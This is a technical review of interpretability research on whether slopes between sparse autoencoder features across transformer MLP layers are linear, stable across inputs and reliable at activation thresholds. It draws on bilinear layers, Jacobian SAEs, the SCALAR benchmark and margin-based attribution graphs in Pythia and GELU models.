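For ordinary MLPs, these formulas describe only a neighbourhood of one input, because $\varphi''(z_\ell)$ changes as the neurons move. A bilinear layer avoids this problem. It is a gated MLP whose gate has no activation function:

$$\text{MLP}(x)=P\big((Wx)\odot(Vx)\big).$$

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, show that the layer's output along any direction is $x^{\top}Qx$, where $Q$ is a fixed symmetric matrix computed from the weights. They also rewrite this in terms of SAE features. If the upstream decoder has no bias, the raw score of a downstream feature is

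$$r_i=b_i+\sum_j\sum_k B_{jk}\,s_j s_k,\qquad B_{jk}=d_j^{\top}Q\,d_k .$$

Holding every upstream feature fixed except $s_j=t$ gives the feature-to-feature function before the activation rule:

$$r_i(t)=B_{jj}\,t^2+2\Big(\sum_{k\neq j}B_{jk}s_k\Big)t+\text{constant}.$$

This is an exact parabola. Its curvature, $2B_{jj}$, is the same on every input, and so is the mixed derivative, $2B_{jk}$. Context changes only the parabola's linear and constant terms. If $B_{jj}$ is zero, the function is a straight line on every input, and its slope depends only on which other features are active.

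Sharkey (2023) had already pointed out, in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, that the effects of features in a bilinear layer are sums over pairs, so a researcher can study each pair separately. In a standard MLP, the interaction between two features can depend on all the others, so $H_{jk}$ depends on $z$.

Biases in the layer or the decoder add linear terms to the raw score, which give each slope a part that doesn't depend on context. The function is still quadratic, as *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) shows by appending a constant 1 to the input vector. This holds for a single layer, but feeding one bilinear layer into another produces a polynomial of degree four.

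Pearce and colleagues found a clear case of straight functions with changing slopes in a six-layer bilinear transformer trained on simple stories. One downstream feature activates after words such as "not" and "never", and makes the model more likely to continue with positive words such as "good" or "safe". Its strongest interactions are between upstream features for negation and upstream features that promote negative words such as "bad". For both kinds of upstream feature, the self-interaction $B_{jj}$ is close to zero.

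Changing the "bad" feature on one input would therefore trace an almost straight line, with a high slope after "not" and a much lower one without a negation. The researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit, so it shows that a trained model can contain such functions but not how common they are.

The matrix $Q$ for this feature has two eigenvalues that stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. An eigenvalue gives the curvature along a particular direction in the input space, up to a factor of 2. A simple identity explains why opposite signs make sense here:

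$$st=\tfrac14(s+t)^2-\tfrac14(s-t)^2 .$$

The product has no curvature along $s$ alone or $t$ alone, because the curvatures of the two squares cancel. When $s$ and $t$ rise by equal amounts, only the first square changes, and the function bends upwards. Changing features one at a time can miss this curvature completely.

Often only a few such directions matter. In three bilinear language models, Pearce and colleagues approximated the activations of SAE features using only the largest eigenvalues of each feature's matrix. For most features, an approximation with two eigenvalues correlated above 0.75 with the true activation on inputs where the feature was active. Where two eigenvalues are enough, the context can affect a slope only through the input's position along two directions. The result depends on the SAE, though. Training one SAE 16 times as long raised the average correlation from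 0.17 to 0.59 but barely improved its reconstruction error.

### How much carries over to ordinary gated MLPs

With an activation function in the gate, a layer has no exact form of this kind, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes. Its curvature is still easy to derive. Suppose one unit of an upstream feature moves a neuron's two projections, $g$ and $u$, by $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The second derivative of the neuron's output $\sigma(g)\,u$ is

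$$\sigma''(g)\,u\,\alpha^2+2\,\sigma'(g)\,\alpha\beta .$$

For a SiLU gate with a large positive $g$, $\sigma''$ is close to 0 and $\sigma'$ is close to 1, so the expression is about $2\alpha\beta$, the same as for a bilinear neuron. For a large negative $g$, both terms nearly vanish unless $u$ is very large. A gated neuron therefore behaves much like a bilinear neuron that can be switched off, with extra curvature around the switching point.

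According to the survey, researchers who want a bilinear layer have to train the model from scratch. Pearce and colleagues came close to a counterexample with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. They gradually made its gates linear over 120 million tokens of further training, then trained it on another 280 million. Its loss ended about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept its original nonlinear gates, and the gap was still shrinking.

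Another option is to fit a quadratic to the unmodified network. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives the best quadratic approximation to an ordinary or gated MLP for normally distributed inputs. For a small ReLU network that classifies handwritten digits, quadratics explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs. Such a fit takes into account the bends between inputs, whereas second derivatives at a single input are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. But a network with one hidden layer that classifies simple images is very different from an MLP layer in a language model, and a quadratic that fits the outputs well overall could still give inaccurate slopes for individual pairs of features.

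## What happens when an upstream feature changes by a large amount

Farnik and colleagues tested whether feature-to-feature functions stay nearly straight in a trained language model, since the curvature formulas only show how they could. They changed one upstream feature at a time, across millions of feature pairs, and the slope usually predicted how the downstream feature changed.

They needed this result for their Jacobian SAEs because they hoped the few large slopes left after training would identify the features that really depend on each other. If a large change could still have a large effect where the slope is near zero, the training might hide connections instead of removing them.

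### The autoencoders and the models

Without the slope penalty ($\lambda=0$), Jacobian training produces two ordinary TopK SAEs. As $\lambda$ grows, the slopes shrink. Reconstruction also gets worse, almost entirely in the downstream SAE.

Farnik and colleagues used three Pythia models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They trained each pair of SAEs on 300 million tokens and chose $\lambda=0.5$ for the largest model and about 1 for the smaller ones. At these values, the slopes are much smaller than between ordinary SAEs, but the reconstructions are only slightly worse. Both kinds of SAE scored about the same on an automated test of how well a language model can explain their features.

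One of the strongest reported connections is in layer 15 of Pythia-410m. Both features activate on tokens like "didn" and "couldn", just before the "'t". The slope between them reaches about 0.4, with an upstream activation of around 20 and a downstream activation of 6 or 7.

### Sweeping one feature over its range

For each test, Farnik and colleagues randomly picked one upstream and one downstream feature from those active on a real input. They then varied the upstream feature from 0 to 5, or to one unit above its actual activation if that was higher. The median activation was 2.5, so a typical sweep ran from zero to twice the median.

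They classify a function as JumpReLU-like if it has the form $a\cdot\text{JumpReLU}(bt+c)$, where $t$ is the upstream activation and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. This includes threshold functions like the earlier example, the same shape in reverse, and simple step functions.

Of 10,000 functions, 88% were linear, 10% were JumpReLU-like and 2% were neither. These functions seem to come from layer 3 of Pythia-70m, although the paper doesn't say so directly. It also doesn't say how close to a straight line a function had to be to count as linear. Farnik and colleagues plotted a random selection of the 2% and found that all but a few were only mildly curved.

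They repeated the classification with a million functions per setting, covering different layers of all three models, several values of $\lambda$ in two of them, and different dictionary sizes and values of $k$ in Pythia-70m. The paper presents these results, including the share of linear functions for ordinary SAEs, only as charts. It describes the findings as qualitatively the same across models. The only trend it describes in the text is that Jacobian SAEs have a "noticeably higher" share of linear functions than ordinary SAEs.

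### Subtracting 1

In a second test, Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from the upstream activation and compared the size of the downstream change with the size of the Jacobian entry. The two are equal if the function is a straight line. In layer 15 of Pythia-410m, they were nearly equal for 97.7% of 10 million feature pairs.

In layer 3 of Pythia-70m, the figure was 97.5% of 10,000 pairs. Another 2.1% formed a cluster in which the slope was near zero but the downstream feature changed a lot, typically because it switched off. The remaining 0.4% were scattered outliers.

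These figures are higher than 88% because a JumpReLU-like function can also pass the test. If the downstream feature stays on when the upstream feature drops from 2.5 to 1.5, the slope predicts the change correctly. Removing the upstream feature altogether could still cross a jump that the smaller step doesn't reach. The paper doesn't report how often the slope predicts the effect of removal, but the slope should do so for at least the 88% of functions classified as linear.

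For a strongly active feature, subtracting 1 is a small change. The "didn" feature would go from about 20 to 19. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence ending in "although it didn", the slope is 0.394, the upstream activation is 18.1 and the downstream activation is 6.2. Extrapolating from the slope, removing the upstream feature should lower the downstream activation by 7.1, but it can't fall by more than 6.2. The function therefore can't be a straight line all the way to zero, even though the slope might predict the effect of subtracting 1 perfectly. The same is true of all twelve examples the paper lists for this pair. (The paper lists absolute values, but the two activations rise together from one example to the next, so the slope is almost certainly positive.)

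This is only one pair, and the error is moderate. But the pair is among the strongest connections in the layer, and a circuit would include those connections.

### Measuring the bend directly

The second derivatives were close to zero for most functions, which is further evidence that these functions are nearly linear. For each sweep, Farnik and colleagues recorded the second derivative's mean, mean absolute value and maximum.

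The plain mean is a weak test. Over a sweep from 0 to 5, the mean second derivative of a smooth function $f$ is

$$\frac{1}{5}\int_0^5 f''(t)\,dt=\frac{f'(5)-f'(0)}{5},$$

so a function that bends upwards and then back down by the same amount gets a score of zero. Taking the absolute value first solves this problem.

But all three measures depend on how large the function is. If a slope rises from 0.0007 to 0.0014 while the upstream activation rises by 2.5, the second derivative is only about 0.0003. That would look like zero on most charts, even though the slope has doubled. Dividing the second derivative by the slope would show how inaccurate the slope becomes as the activation changes, but the paper doesn't report this ratio.

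### Most of the slopes are tiny

A slope of 0.0007 is typical for one of these models. Farnik and colleagues took pairs of features that were active together in a sample of web text and calculated the average absolute slope for each pair:

| Model and layer | Median pair | Mean over pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, layer 3 | 0.0087 | 0.0133 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 7 | 0.0045 | 0.0072 |
| Pythia-410m, layer 15 | 0.0007 | 0.0019 |

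The strongest connection described above has a slope nearly 600 times that of the median pair in the same layer.

This makes the 97.7% hard to interpret. For a median pair in Pythia-410m, the slope predicts that subtracting 1 will change the downstream activation by 0.0007. If the actual change were 0 or 0.002, the prediction would be far off in relative terms, but the point would still appear to lie on the line in a plot that includes slopes of 0.4. The paper doesn't define "nearly equal". If it means a small absolute difference, most pairs could qualify simply because the downstream activation barely changes. The result is much more impressive if it means a small percentage difference.

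Even the weaker reading is useful for training Jacobian SAEs. It means that when a slope is near zero, subtracting 1 from the upstream feature has almost no effect, except in about 2% of cases. So the penalty mostly removes connections, at least for changes of this size.

The 88% and 97.7% figures are less useful to someone who wants to use the large slopes as edges in a circuit. Neither gives more weight to stronger connections, so both mostly describe pairs that no one would include in a circuit. Repeating the tests on pairs with slopes above, say, 0.01 would show whether the strong connections are equally straight.

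The penalty probably also explains part of the high linear share, because it pushes slopes towards zero and a flat line is a linear function. An upstream feature with almost no effect on the raw score will also rarely push the downstream feature across its threshold. Some of the extra linear functions in Jacobian SAEs may therefore be flat, rather than strong connections that training has made linear. This is a reason to be careful about applying the 88% figure to ordinary SAEs, which most circuit research uses.

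### What the sample leaves out

These tests used only pairs of active features, so they leave out inactive features, as the masked Jacobian does. In Pythia-410m, about 65,500 downstream features are inactive at any token, and the tests don't measure how many of them a large upstream change would activate.

Each sweep also kept the other upstream features fixed, so the 88% doesn't show whether slopes stay the same across inputs.

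The percentages are for single pairs, but changing one upstream feature affects all the downstream features at once. With 32 of them active, a failure rate of 2.3% per pair means an average of about 0.7 wrong predictions each time someone subtracts 1 from an upstream feature. If the failures were independent, about half of these interventions would include at least one wrong prediction.

### Smaller or sparser?

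The size of the slopes also matters for Farnik and colleagues' claim that models learn sparse computations, in which each output feature depends on only a few input features. Their evidence is that far fewer Jacobian entries exceed small thresholds such as 0.01 in trained models than in models with random weights.

A commenter on Farnik's LessWrong post objected that rescaling alone could produce the same result. If training only multiplied the MLP's output by a small constant, every slope would shrink by the same factor and fewer would exceed the threshold, but each output feature would still depend on as many input features as before.

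A made-up block of 1,024 slopes shows the problem. Suppose that 24 of them are 0.3 and the other 1,000 are 0.015.

| Change to the block | Entries above 0.01 | Sum of entries | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | 22.2 | 0.30 |
| Halve every entry | 24 | 11.1 | 0.15 |
| Shrink only the small entries, to 0.0039 | 24 | 11.1 | 0.30 |

Only the last change makes the block sparser in the intended sense. The count and the sum are the same for both changes, but the largest entry differs.

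The paper's appendix uses this idea to compare different norms of the Jacobian, which measure its overall size. The $L_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute entries, and higher norms such as $L_4$ depend increasingly on the largest entries. If the penalty only made the Jacobian smaller, all the norms would fall at about the same rate. Farnik and colleagues found that the Jacobian in layer 4 of Pythia-70m became slightly smaller, but that most of the change was an increase in sparsity.

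This is a good answer for the comparison between Jacobian and ordinary SAEs, but the commenter was asking about trained and random models, which the appendix doesn't compare in this way. Farnik agreed with much of the objection and said that more data on trained and random models would be useful, but did not consider that comparison a central claim of the paper. The commenter had suggested measures that don't depend on scale, such as the ratio of the $L_1$ and $L_2$ norms. Farnik thought that dividing by the $L_4$ norm or the largest entry would work better, because the $L_2$ norm depends too much on the many small entries.

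The commenter also pointed out that even these measures depend on the units of individual features. Stretching the model's activations along one downstream feature's direction and retraining the SAEs will increase that feature's activations and slopes without changing the computation. Farnik's reply doesn't address this point separately.

Rescaling can't make a curved function straight, so the objection doesn't directly affect the 88% if the linearity test accounts for scale. It does affect any test based on absolute errors. Dividing every downstream activation by 100 would also divide every prediction error by 100, so the scatter plot would look better even though the slopes were no more accurate.

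### Cutting many connections at once

Even if each small slope means a small effect, many small effects could add up. Suppose a downstream feature has one strong connection with a slope of 0.3 and 31 weak ones with the median slope, and every upstream feature has an activation of 2.5. Removing the strong connection changes the downstream feature by 0.75. Removing all the weak ones would change it by at most 0.05 in Pythia-410m. In Pythia-70m, where the median slope is larger, it would change by at most 0.67, nearly the effect of removing the strong one. Both maximums assume that the weak effects all have the same sign, since effects with opposite signs would partly cancel.

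SCALAR, a benchmark by Fillingham and colleagues, measures what happens when many connections are removed at once. It uses a four-layer toy model with 216,000 parameters, which they trained to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. For each MLP, they trained pairs of ordinary TopK SAEs and pairs of Jacobian SAEs. Each pair has 512 features on each side of the MLP, so it has 262,144 possible connections.

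They first rank the connections by importance using integrated gradients, a method that averages the slope along a path instead of taking it at one point. The path runs from all upstream features at zero to their actual activations $s$. The importance of upstream feature $j$ for downstream feature $i$ on one input is

$$a_{ij}=s_j\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial s_j}(zs)\,dz,$$

where $f_i$ is the downstream activation and $z$ is the position along the path. Fillingham and colleagues approximate the integral with five points and combine the results from 576 samples of text.

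They then keep only the top $n$ connections. For each downstream feature, they set to zero every upstream feature that no longer connects to it, run the MLP and record that downstream feature's activation. After doing this for all the downstream features, they run the rest of the model and measure how much its predictions differ from the original model's. They repeat this for 35 values of $n$, from 1 to 262,144, and plot the difference against $n$. The SCALAR score is the area under this curve, so a lower score is better.

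SCALAR tests whether SAEs trained to have small Jacobian entries still work after losing many of their connections. It doesn't directly test whether connections with small entries are safe to remove, because its ranking doesn't use the Jacobian at the actual input.

The score also depends heavily on how well the SAEs reconstruct the model's activations. Reconstruction errors change the predictions even when every connection is in place, and half the width of the curve covers cases where more than half the connections remain. Fillingham and colleagues therefore also calculate a variant that compares the predictions with those of the model running on the SAEs' reconstructions, with no connections cut. In the table, a positive number means that Jacobian SAEs did better than TopK SAEs:

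| Layer | TopK score | Jacobian SAE score | Improvement | Improvement in the variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 977 | 6,860 | −602% | −4% |
| 1 | 55,500 | 41,900 | 24.5% | 48% |
| 2 | 157,000 | 142,000 | 9.6% | 31% |
| 3 | 135,000 | 154,000 | −14.1% | −74% |

Fillingham and colleagues report an overall improvement of 8.54%, but this seems to be an arithmetic error. Their table gives the scores for layers 0 and 1 in units of 10,000 and those for layers 2 and 3 in units of 100,000. Adding the printed numbers without the units gives 8.57 for TopK SAEs and 7.84 for Jacobian SAEs, a reduction of 8.54%. With the units included, the totals are about 348,000 and 345,000, so the real improvement is about 1%, well within the measurement error.

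The results for individual layers don't have this problem. The −602% in layer 0 comes from two scores that are both tiny compared with those in the other layers, so the gains in layers 1 and 2 and the loss in layer 3 are more informative.

Tuning could explain some of the differences. Fillingham and colleagues tried twelve nonzero values of $\lambda$ for each layer and reported the one with the best score. In layers 0 and 3, none of them did as well as $\lambda=0$. In layer 0, even the smallest value made the score more than seven times worse, so they suspect that the best value is outside the range they tried. They also think the penalty may just work less well in these two layers. Choosing the best of twelve noisy results also makes the gains in layers 1 and 2 look slightly larger than they are.

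The variant more strongly supports the idea that small slopes mean small combined effects, at least in the two middle layers. The benefit there is two to three times as large when reconstruction errors don't count against the Jacobian SAEs, and a heavier penalty increases it further. At the highest $\lambda$ in layer 2, the variant score is 91% lower than for TopK SAEs, but the main score is about 2.6 times as high because the SAEs describe the model much worse. Some of the 91% may simply reflect that cutting connections does less damage when the SAEs capture less of the computation.

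In layer 3, training for small slopes made the SAEs more sensitive to losing connections at every value of $\lambda$, even in the variant. These results come only from the toy model, because Fillingham and colleagues left Jacobian SAEs out of the smaller version of the benchmark they later ran on GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters).

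## Thresholds that a derivative does not see

The MLPs in Pythia models are smooth, so any jump in a downstream activation comes from the SAE's activation rule. A slope measured on either side of the jump contains no information about it.

### Three ways to miss a jump

A downstream feature's activation drops to zero when its raw score falls below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2, the raw score is 2.05, the upstream activation is 2.5 and the slope is 0.1. Removing the upstream feature lowers the raw score by 0.25, to 1.8. The slope predicts that the activation will also fall by 0.25, but it falls by 2.05 because the remaining 1.8 is below the threshold and is set to zero. The error equals this discarded score, so even a tiny change that crosses the threshold produces an error about as large as the threshold, whereas errors from curvature vanish as the change gets smaller.

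An inactive feature can switch on even though its Jacobian entry is zero. Suppose the raw score is 1.9 instead, with the same threshold and upstream feature. If the upstream activation rises from 2.5 to 4, the raw score reaches 2.05 and the feature's activation jumps from 0 to 2.05. A feature with a raw score of −5 also has a Jacobian entry of zero, although no realistic change would switch it on.

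Under TopK, a feature can also switch off because a different one grew. Suppose TopK keeps two features, and P, Q and R have raw scores of 3.0, 2.1 and 2.0. An upstream feature affects only R's score, with a slope of 0.1. Raising the upstream feature by 2 lifts R's score to 2.2, so R's activation jumps from zero to 2.2 and Q's drops from 2.1 to zero. The Jacobian computed before the change predicts neither, because all three of its entries are zero: P and Q don't depend on the upstream feature, and R was inactive.

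### The cluster off the line

When Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from upstream activations in layer 3 of Pythia-70m, 2.1% of the pairs formed a cluster with near-zero slopes but large changes in the downstream activation, and another 0.4% were outliers. They explain that the functions in both groups are typically JumpReLU-like and that the upstream activation is close to the jump, so subtracting 1 moves it into the flat region where the downstream activation is zero. They support this with hand-picked plots and don't report how many pairs in the two groups fit the description.

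An upstream feature can switch a downstream feature off even when the slope between them is almost zero. At a slope of 0.0087, the median for this layer, subtracting 1 from the upstream feature changes the downstream feature's raw score by less than 0.01. So either the downstream feature was already within about 0.01 of the cutoff, or a competing feature's score rose above its score. Both can happen because these SAEs use TopK, and the scatter plot doesn't show which one did.

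When a feature switches off, TopK activates a previously inactive one in its place. The test sampled only active features, so it missed the features that switched on, which should be about as common as those that switched off.

### Raw score or activation?

Measuring the raw score removes the jump, as in the earlier example with two ReLU neurons. Raw scores also have informative slopes for inactive features. For example, the one with a score of 1.9 has a raw-score slope of 0.1, although its Jacobian entry is zero.

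The drawback is that a raw score alone doesn't determine whether the feature fires. With JumpReLU, the score must be compared with the feature's fixed threshold, and with TopK, it must be compared with the competitors' scores. In the example, Q switches off even though its raw score stays at 2.1. Predicting the active set after a change therefore requires the raw-score slopes of all the downstream features, including the tens of thousands that the masked Jacobian leaves out.

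### Selecting the features again

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tests this approach. A feature's margin is the distance its raw score can move, with all other scores fixed, before the feature switches on or off. If $\theta_k$ is the $k$th largest raw score at a token, the margin under TopK is

$$\mu_i=\begin{cases} r_i-\max(\theta_{k+1},0) & \text{if the feature is active}\\ r_i-\max(\theta_k,0) & \text{if it is inactive.}\end{cases}$$

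In the example, Q's margin is 0.1 and R's is −0.1. For JumpReLU, the margin is the raw score minus the feature's threshold.

Li uses five public pairs of TopK SAEs, four for versions of Pythia-70M and one for Pythia-160M. Each SAE has 32,768 features and keeps 16 of them active, or 32 for Pythia-160M. Li also tests a public pair of ReLU SAEs and eight newly trained TopK pairs. In every pair, the SAEs sit before and after a whole transformer block, so the connections between them run through attention and the skip connection as well as the MLP.

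At 512 token positions, Li multiplied the activation of each active upstream feature by 0, 0.5 or 0.9. On the public TopK pairs, zeroing a feature changed the set of active downstream features in 74% to 89% of cases, and even a 10% reduction did so in 19% to 25%. When zeroing a feature changed the active set, the features that switched on or off accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the squared change in downstream activations.

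On the ReLU pair, zeroing a feature also switched some downstream feature on or off in 69% of cases, but the features that switched accounted for only 5% of the squared change. A ReLU feature's activation rises continuously from zero, while a TopK feature's activation jumps from zero to roughly the cutoff. Switching is therefore common under both rules, but it is a serious problem for the slope only under TopK, because of the jump.

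Li then compares two ways of predicting the new activations from the slopes of the raw scores. The standard graph applies the predicted changes only to the features that were already active. The margin graph adds the predicted changes to all the raw scores and applies TopK again. The table gives the median error after setting one feature to zero, as a fraction of the size of the true change. For the last column, Li also recomputes the attention weights exactly.

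| SAE pair | Standard graph | Margin graph | Exact attention weights, then select again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3–4 | 0.739 | 0.121 | 0.072 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 1–2 | 0.803 | 0.073 | 0.049 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 4–5 | 0.784 | 0.106 | 0.075 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6–7 | 0.774 | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3–4 | 0.794 | 0.128 | 0.058 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3–4, ReLU | 0.075 | 0.022 | – |

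Li proves that the margin graph is exact if the block is linear along the change, so its remaining error comes from curvature. The slopes are therefore fairly accurate when one feature is removed, and most of the standard graph's error comes from assuming that the same features stay active.

Curvature becomes a large source of error when many features are removed together. On the Pythia-70M pair at layers 3 and 4, removing all 16 active upstream features gave an error of 0.670 for the margin graph and 0.631 for the standard graph. Averaging the slopes at five points along the path before selecting again reduced the error to 0.124.

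In another comparison relevant to displacement, Li kept all the raw scores but judged each feature against the cutoff from before the change, as if TopK had a fixed threshold. Pooled over the three sizes of change, the error on the same pair was 0.516, compared with 0.564 for the standard graph and 0.033 for the margin graph. Nearly all the improvement came from letting the cutoff move. Part of this gain may be an artefact. The old cutoff is the score of the weakest active feature, so any fall in that score would switch the feature off in this test, even with no competitor nearby.

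Slopes alone are also a poor guide to which inactive features will switch on, because a feature's distance from the cutoff matters too. Li compared several methods of picking the new features, given the true number to pick. Choosing the features with the largest predicted rise in raw score was right 2.6% of the time, and choosing those nearest the cutoff was right 43% of the time. Ranking by the predicted new score, which combines the two, was right 85% of the time.

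Rerunning the block is better still for someone who only wants the answer for a few interventions. On an Nvidia A100, rerunning it took 2.9 milliseconds for 48 interventions at one token, while the margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds.

### How much of this is the MLP?

Li's results don't measure the MLP separately. The closest is the last column of the table, where Li recomputes the attention weights but still treats the MLP as linear. This lowers the margin graph's error by 16% to 55%, so changes in the attention weights cause a substantial part of the curvature error on most pairs. The rest comes from the MLP and the normalization steps, in unknown proportions.

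Recomputing the attention weights without selecting again barely helps, lowering the error at layers 3 and 4 from 0.739 to 0.731. The large threshold errors are therefore not a side effect of curved attention weights. But the 74% to 89% figure shouldn't be applied to an MLP alone, because the skip connection carries every upstream change directly to the downstream SAE, and a pair of SAEs around just the MLP has no such path. Farnik and colleagues' cluster is more direct evidence about MLPs, although it comes from SAEs trained to have small slopes and from a different size of change.

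### Does the threshold belong to the model?

One argument for including the jump at a threshold in the description is that the threshold can mark a real difference in the model's activations. In the toy example from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, it separates the low raw scores of an absent concept from the high scores of a present one. Crossing it then means the model has gone from not representing the concept to representing it, and a description without the jump would miss this change.

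One can object that the researcher largely decides where the jump goes. In TopK, the researcher picks $k$. *AbsTopK* (2025) shows that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK can each be derived from a particular penalty on active features, so choosing a rule amounts to choosing a penalty. BatchTopK, a variant described in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so during training, whether a feature stays active at one token can depend on unrelated texts in the same batch.

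JumpReLU learns its thresholds, but they too can depend on a setting. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive how the average training loss changes with a feature's threshold:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial\theta_i}=\Big(\mathbb{E}[I_i\mid r_i=\theta_i]-\kappa\Big)\,\rho_i(\theta_i).$$

Here $\kappa$ is the penalty the researcher sets for each active feature. $I_i$ measures how much worse the reconstruction gets if the feature is dropped at the threshold, and $\rho_i$ is the density of raw scores there. Training stops moving the threshold when the expression is zero. If there are raw scores near the threshold, this happens where the benefit of keeping the feature equals $\kappa$, so changing the penalty changes the threshold.

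But the expression is also zero if $\rho_i$ is zero, that is, if the threshold lies in a gap between low and high scores. Small changes in the penalty would then not move the threshold, and any threshold in the gap would give the same active features. This is when it makes most sense to say that the threshold belongs to the model.

For TopK, the evidence mostly suggests that the cutoff reflects the dictionary rather than the presence of a concept. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) tests features with paraphrases, which keep the meaning the same but turn a feature off if they erase its margin above the cutoff. Rare features are especially vulnerable because they are often close to the cutoff when active. If the cutoff tracked the concept, rewording a sentence shouldn't push the feature across it.

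Retraining an SAE with a different random seed also moves features across the cutoff. Li trained SAEs from different seeds and rewrote the features of one as combinations of features from another. The second SAE could then reproduce 85% of the first one's graph of slopes between active features, measured by squared size. When the second SAE used only its own active features, this fell to 47%. Adding back the 10% of its inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the drop. So the slopes were largely the same in both SAEs, but the sets of active features often differed.

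On the public TopK pairs, the jumps also exaggerate the change inside the model. Li decoded the changes in the features that switched on or off and found that the result was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the whole change in the model's activation vector. The SAE's reconstruction error changed in the opposite direction and cancelled the excess. On the ReLU pair, the ratio was only 0.045.

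This matters when researchers put predicted activations back into a model. Li did this with Pythia-70M on subject-verb agreement prompts, keeping the reconstruction error from before the change. The standard graph predicted the effect on the model's preference for the correct verb with an average error of 0.146. The margin graph's error was 0.285, worse than the 0.237 from predicting no effect. Even the true new activations gave an error of 0.269, so the margin graph's error came mostly from leaving out the change in reconstruction error. This is one task and one SAE pair, but it suggests that a correct list of which features switched can be a poor basis for predicting the model's output.

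Li's experiments do not use JumpReLU SAEs, whose thresholds are more plausibly a property of the model. A histogram of one feature's raw scores over many texts would show whether its threshold falls in a gap or within a continuous range of scores.

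## How much the slope changes from one input to another

Farnik and colleagues held the context fixed in their sweeps, so the sweeps couldn't show how much a slope changes from one text to another. The Jacobian formula doesn't give the size of this change on real text either, and few people have measured it.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu et al., 2024) argues that an MLP has no fixed connections between features, only linear approximations that hold for local changes. This is true, strictly speaking, but how much it matters depends on how much the slope varies between texts. A slope that varied by 5% would be almost as useful as a fixed one, while a slope that kept changing sign would be useless.

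The most direct measurements date from early 2024, when Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda studied how well slopes explain SAE features at an MLP's output. They did the work in two weeks and call it preliminary. They used two tiny models, the one-layer GELU-1L and the two-layer GELU-2L. Both use vectors of length 512 and have 1,024 neurons in each MLP.

### One gradient for each downstream feature

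The four researchers pick a downstream feature and one token of one text, and differentiate the feature's raw score with respect to the MLP's whole input vector. In the notation used for curvature, the result is

$$g_i(x)=\nabla_x\big(e_i\cdot\text{MLP}(x)\big)=\sum_\ell q_\ell\,\varphi'(z_\ell)\,w_\ell .$$

This gradient is a vector with 512 entries. Its dot product with the decoder direction of upstream feature $j$, $g_i(x)\cdot d_j$, is the slope of feature $i$ with respect to feature $j$. One gradient is therefore enough to calculate the slope for every possible upstream feature, including inactive ones, and computing the gradient doesn't require an upstream SAE.

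To compare two inputs, one can take the cosine between their gradients. For upstream directions drawn at random, this cosine $c$ equals the correlation between the slopes on the two inputs. It also gives the probability that a slope has opposite signs on them:

$$P(\text{opposite signs})=\frac{\arccos(c)}{\pi}.$$

No slope changes sign when the cosine is 1, and a sign change is as likely as not when it is 0. But the cosine doesn't depend on length, so it would still be 1 if every slope doubled.

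### More alike where the feature is active

One feature the researchers studied, in the second MLP of GELU-2L, activates on the apostrophe that opens a value in a Python dictionary, like the last character of `{'name': '`. They chose 48 inputs spread roughly evenly over the range of this feature's raw scores and compared every pair of gradients. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula above to each average cosine.

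| Inputs compared | Mean cosine | Chance of opposite signs |
|---|---|---|
| 24 highest-scoring, with each other | 0.70 | 25% |
| 24 lowest-scoring, with each other | 0.31 | 40% |
| Highest-scoring with lowest-scoring | 0.11 | 47% |

The slope at an input where the dictionary feature is strongly active barely predicts the slope at an input where its score is low. It predicts the slope at another high-scoring input fairly well, but a correlation of 0.70 still leaves about half the variance unexplained. Strong connections should keep their sign more often than these percentages suggest, because a large slope has to change more before its sign flips.

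The similarity rises quite suddenly around where the feature starts to fire. The SAE's ReLU can't be the cause, since the researchers differentiated the score before applying the ReLU.

### Using a slope on another input

A more practical test is to take the gradient from one input and see how adding it affects the model on another. The researchers did this with a feature in GELU-1L that activates on the "'t" in words like "don't". They took the feature's gradient at a strongly activating input and added it to the model's activations just before the MLP on five other prompts, each made up of "The quick brown fox" and one more word.

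The table gives the feature's raw score before the change (without the encoder's bias) and how much it rose. The last two columns both compare the gradient on each prompt with the gradient on "The quick brown fox doesn't", but their calculations treat the normalization step before the MLP differently.

| Last word | Score before | Rise in score | Cosine, normalization frozen | Cosine, normalization differentiated |
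|---|---|---|---|---|
| testing | −1.45 | 2.9 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| test | −0.95 | 3.4 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| eat | −0.64 | 4.4 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| will | 1.11 | 5.1 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| dont | 2.52 | 6.1 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

The added vector raised the score every time, so the gradient was useful beyond the input it came from. But it worked only half as well on "testing" as on "dont". The frozen cosine drops by only 19% between those two words, so a change in the gradient's direction can't fully explain the gap. The gradient may also be shorter on "testing", the function may curve, or the normalization may weaken the effect. This is a fairly easy test, because the gradient is the direction in which the score rises fastest on the original input. An ordinary upstream feature would point mostly in other directions.

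The researchers tested ordinary features on the dictionary apostrophe. These features came from an SAE with 16,384 features for the output of GELU-2L's first MLP, which the second MLP receives through the shared channel. The gradient predicts how much each feature should change the dictionary feature's score. The researchers then added the features' decoder directions one at a time, just before the second MLP, and measured how much the score actually changed.

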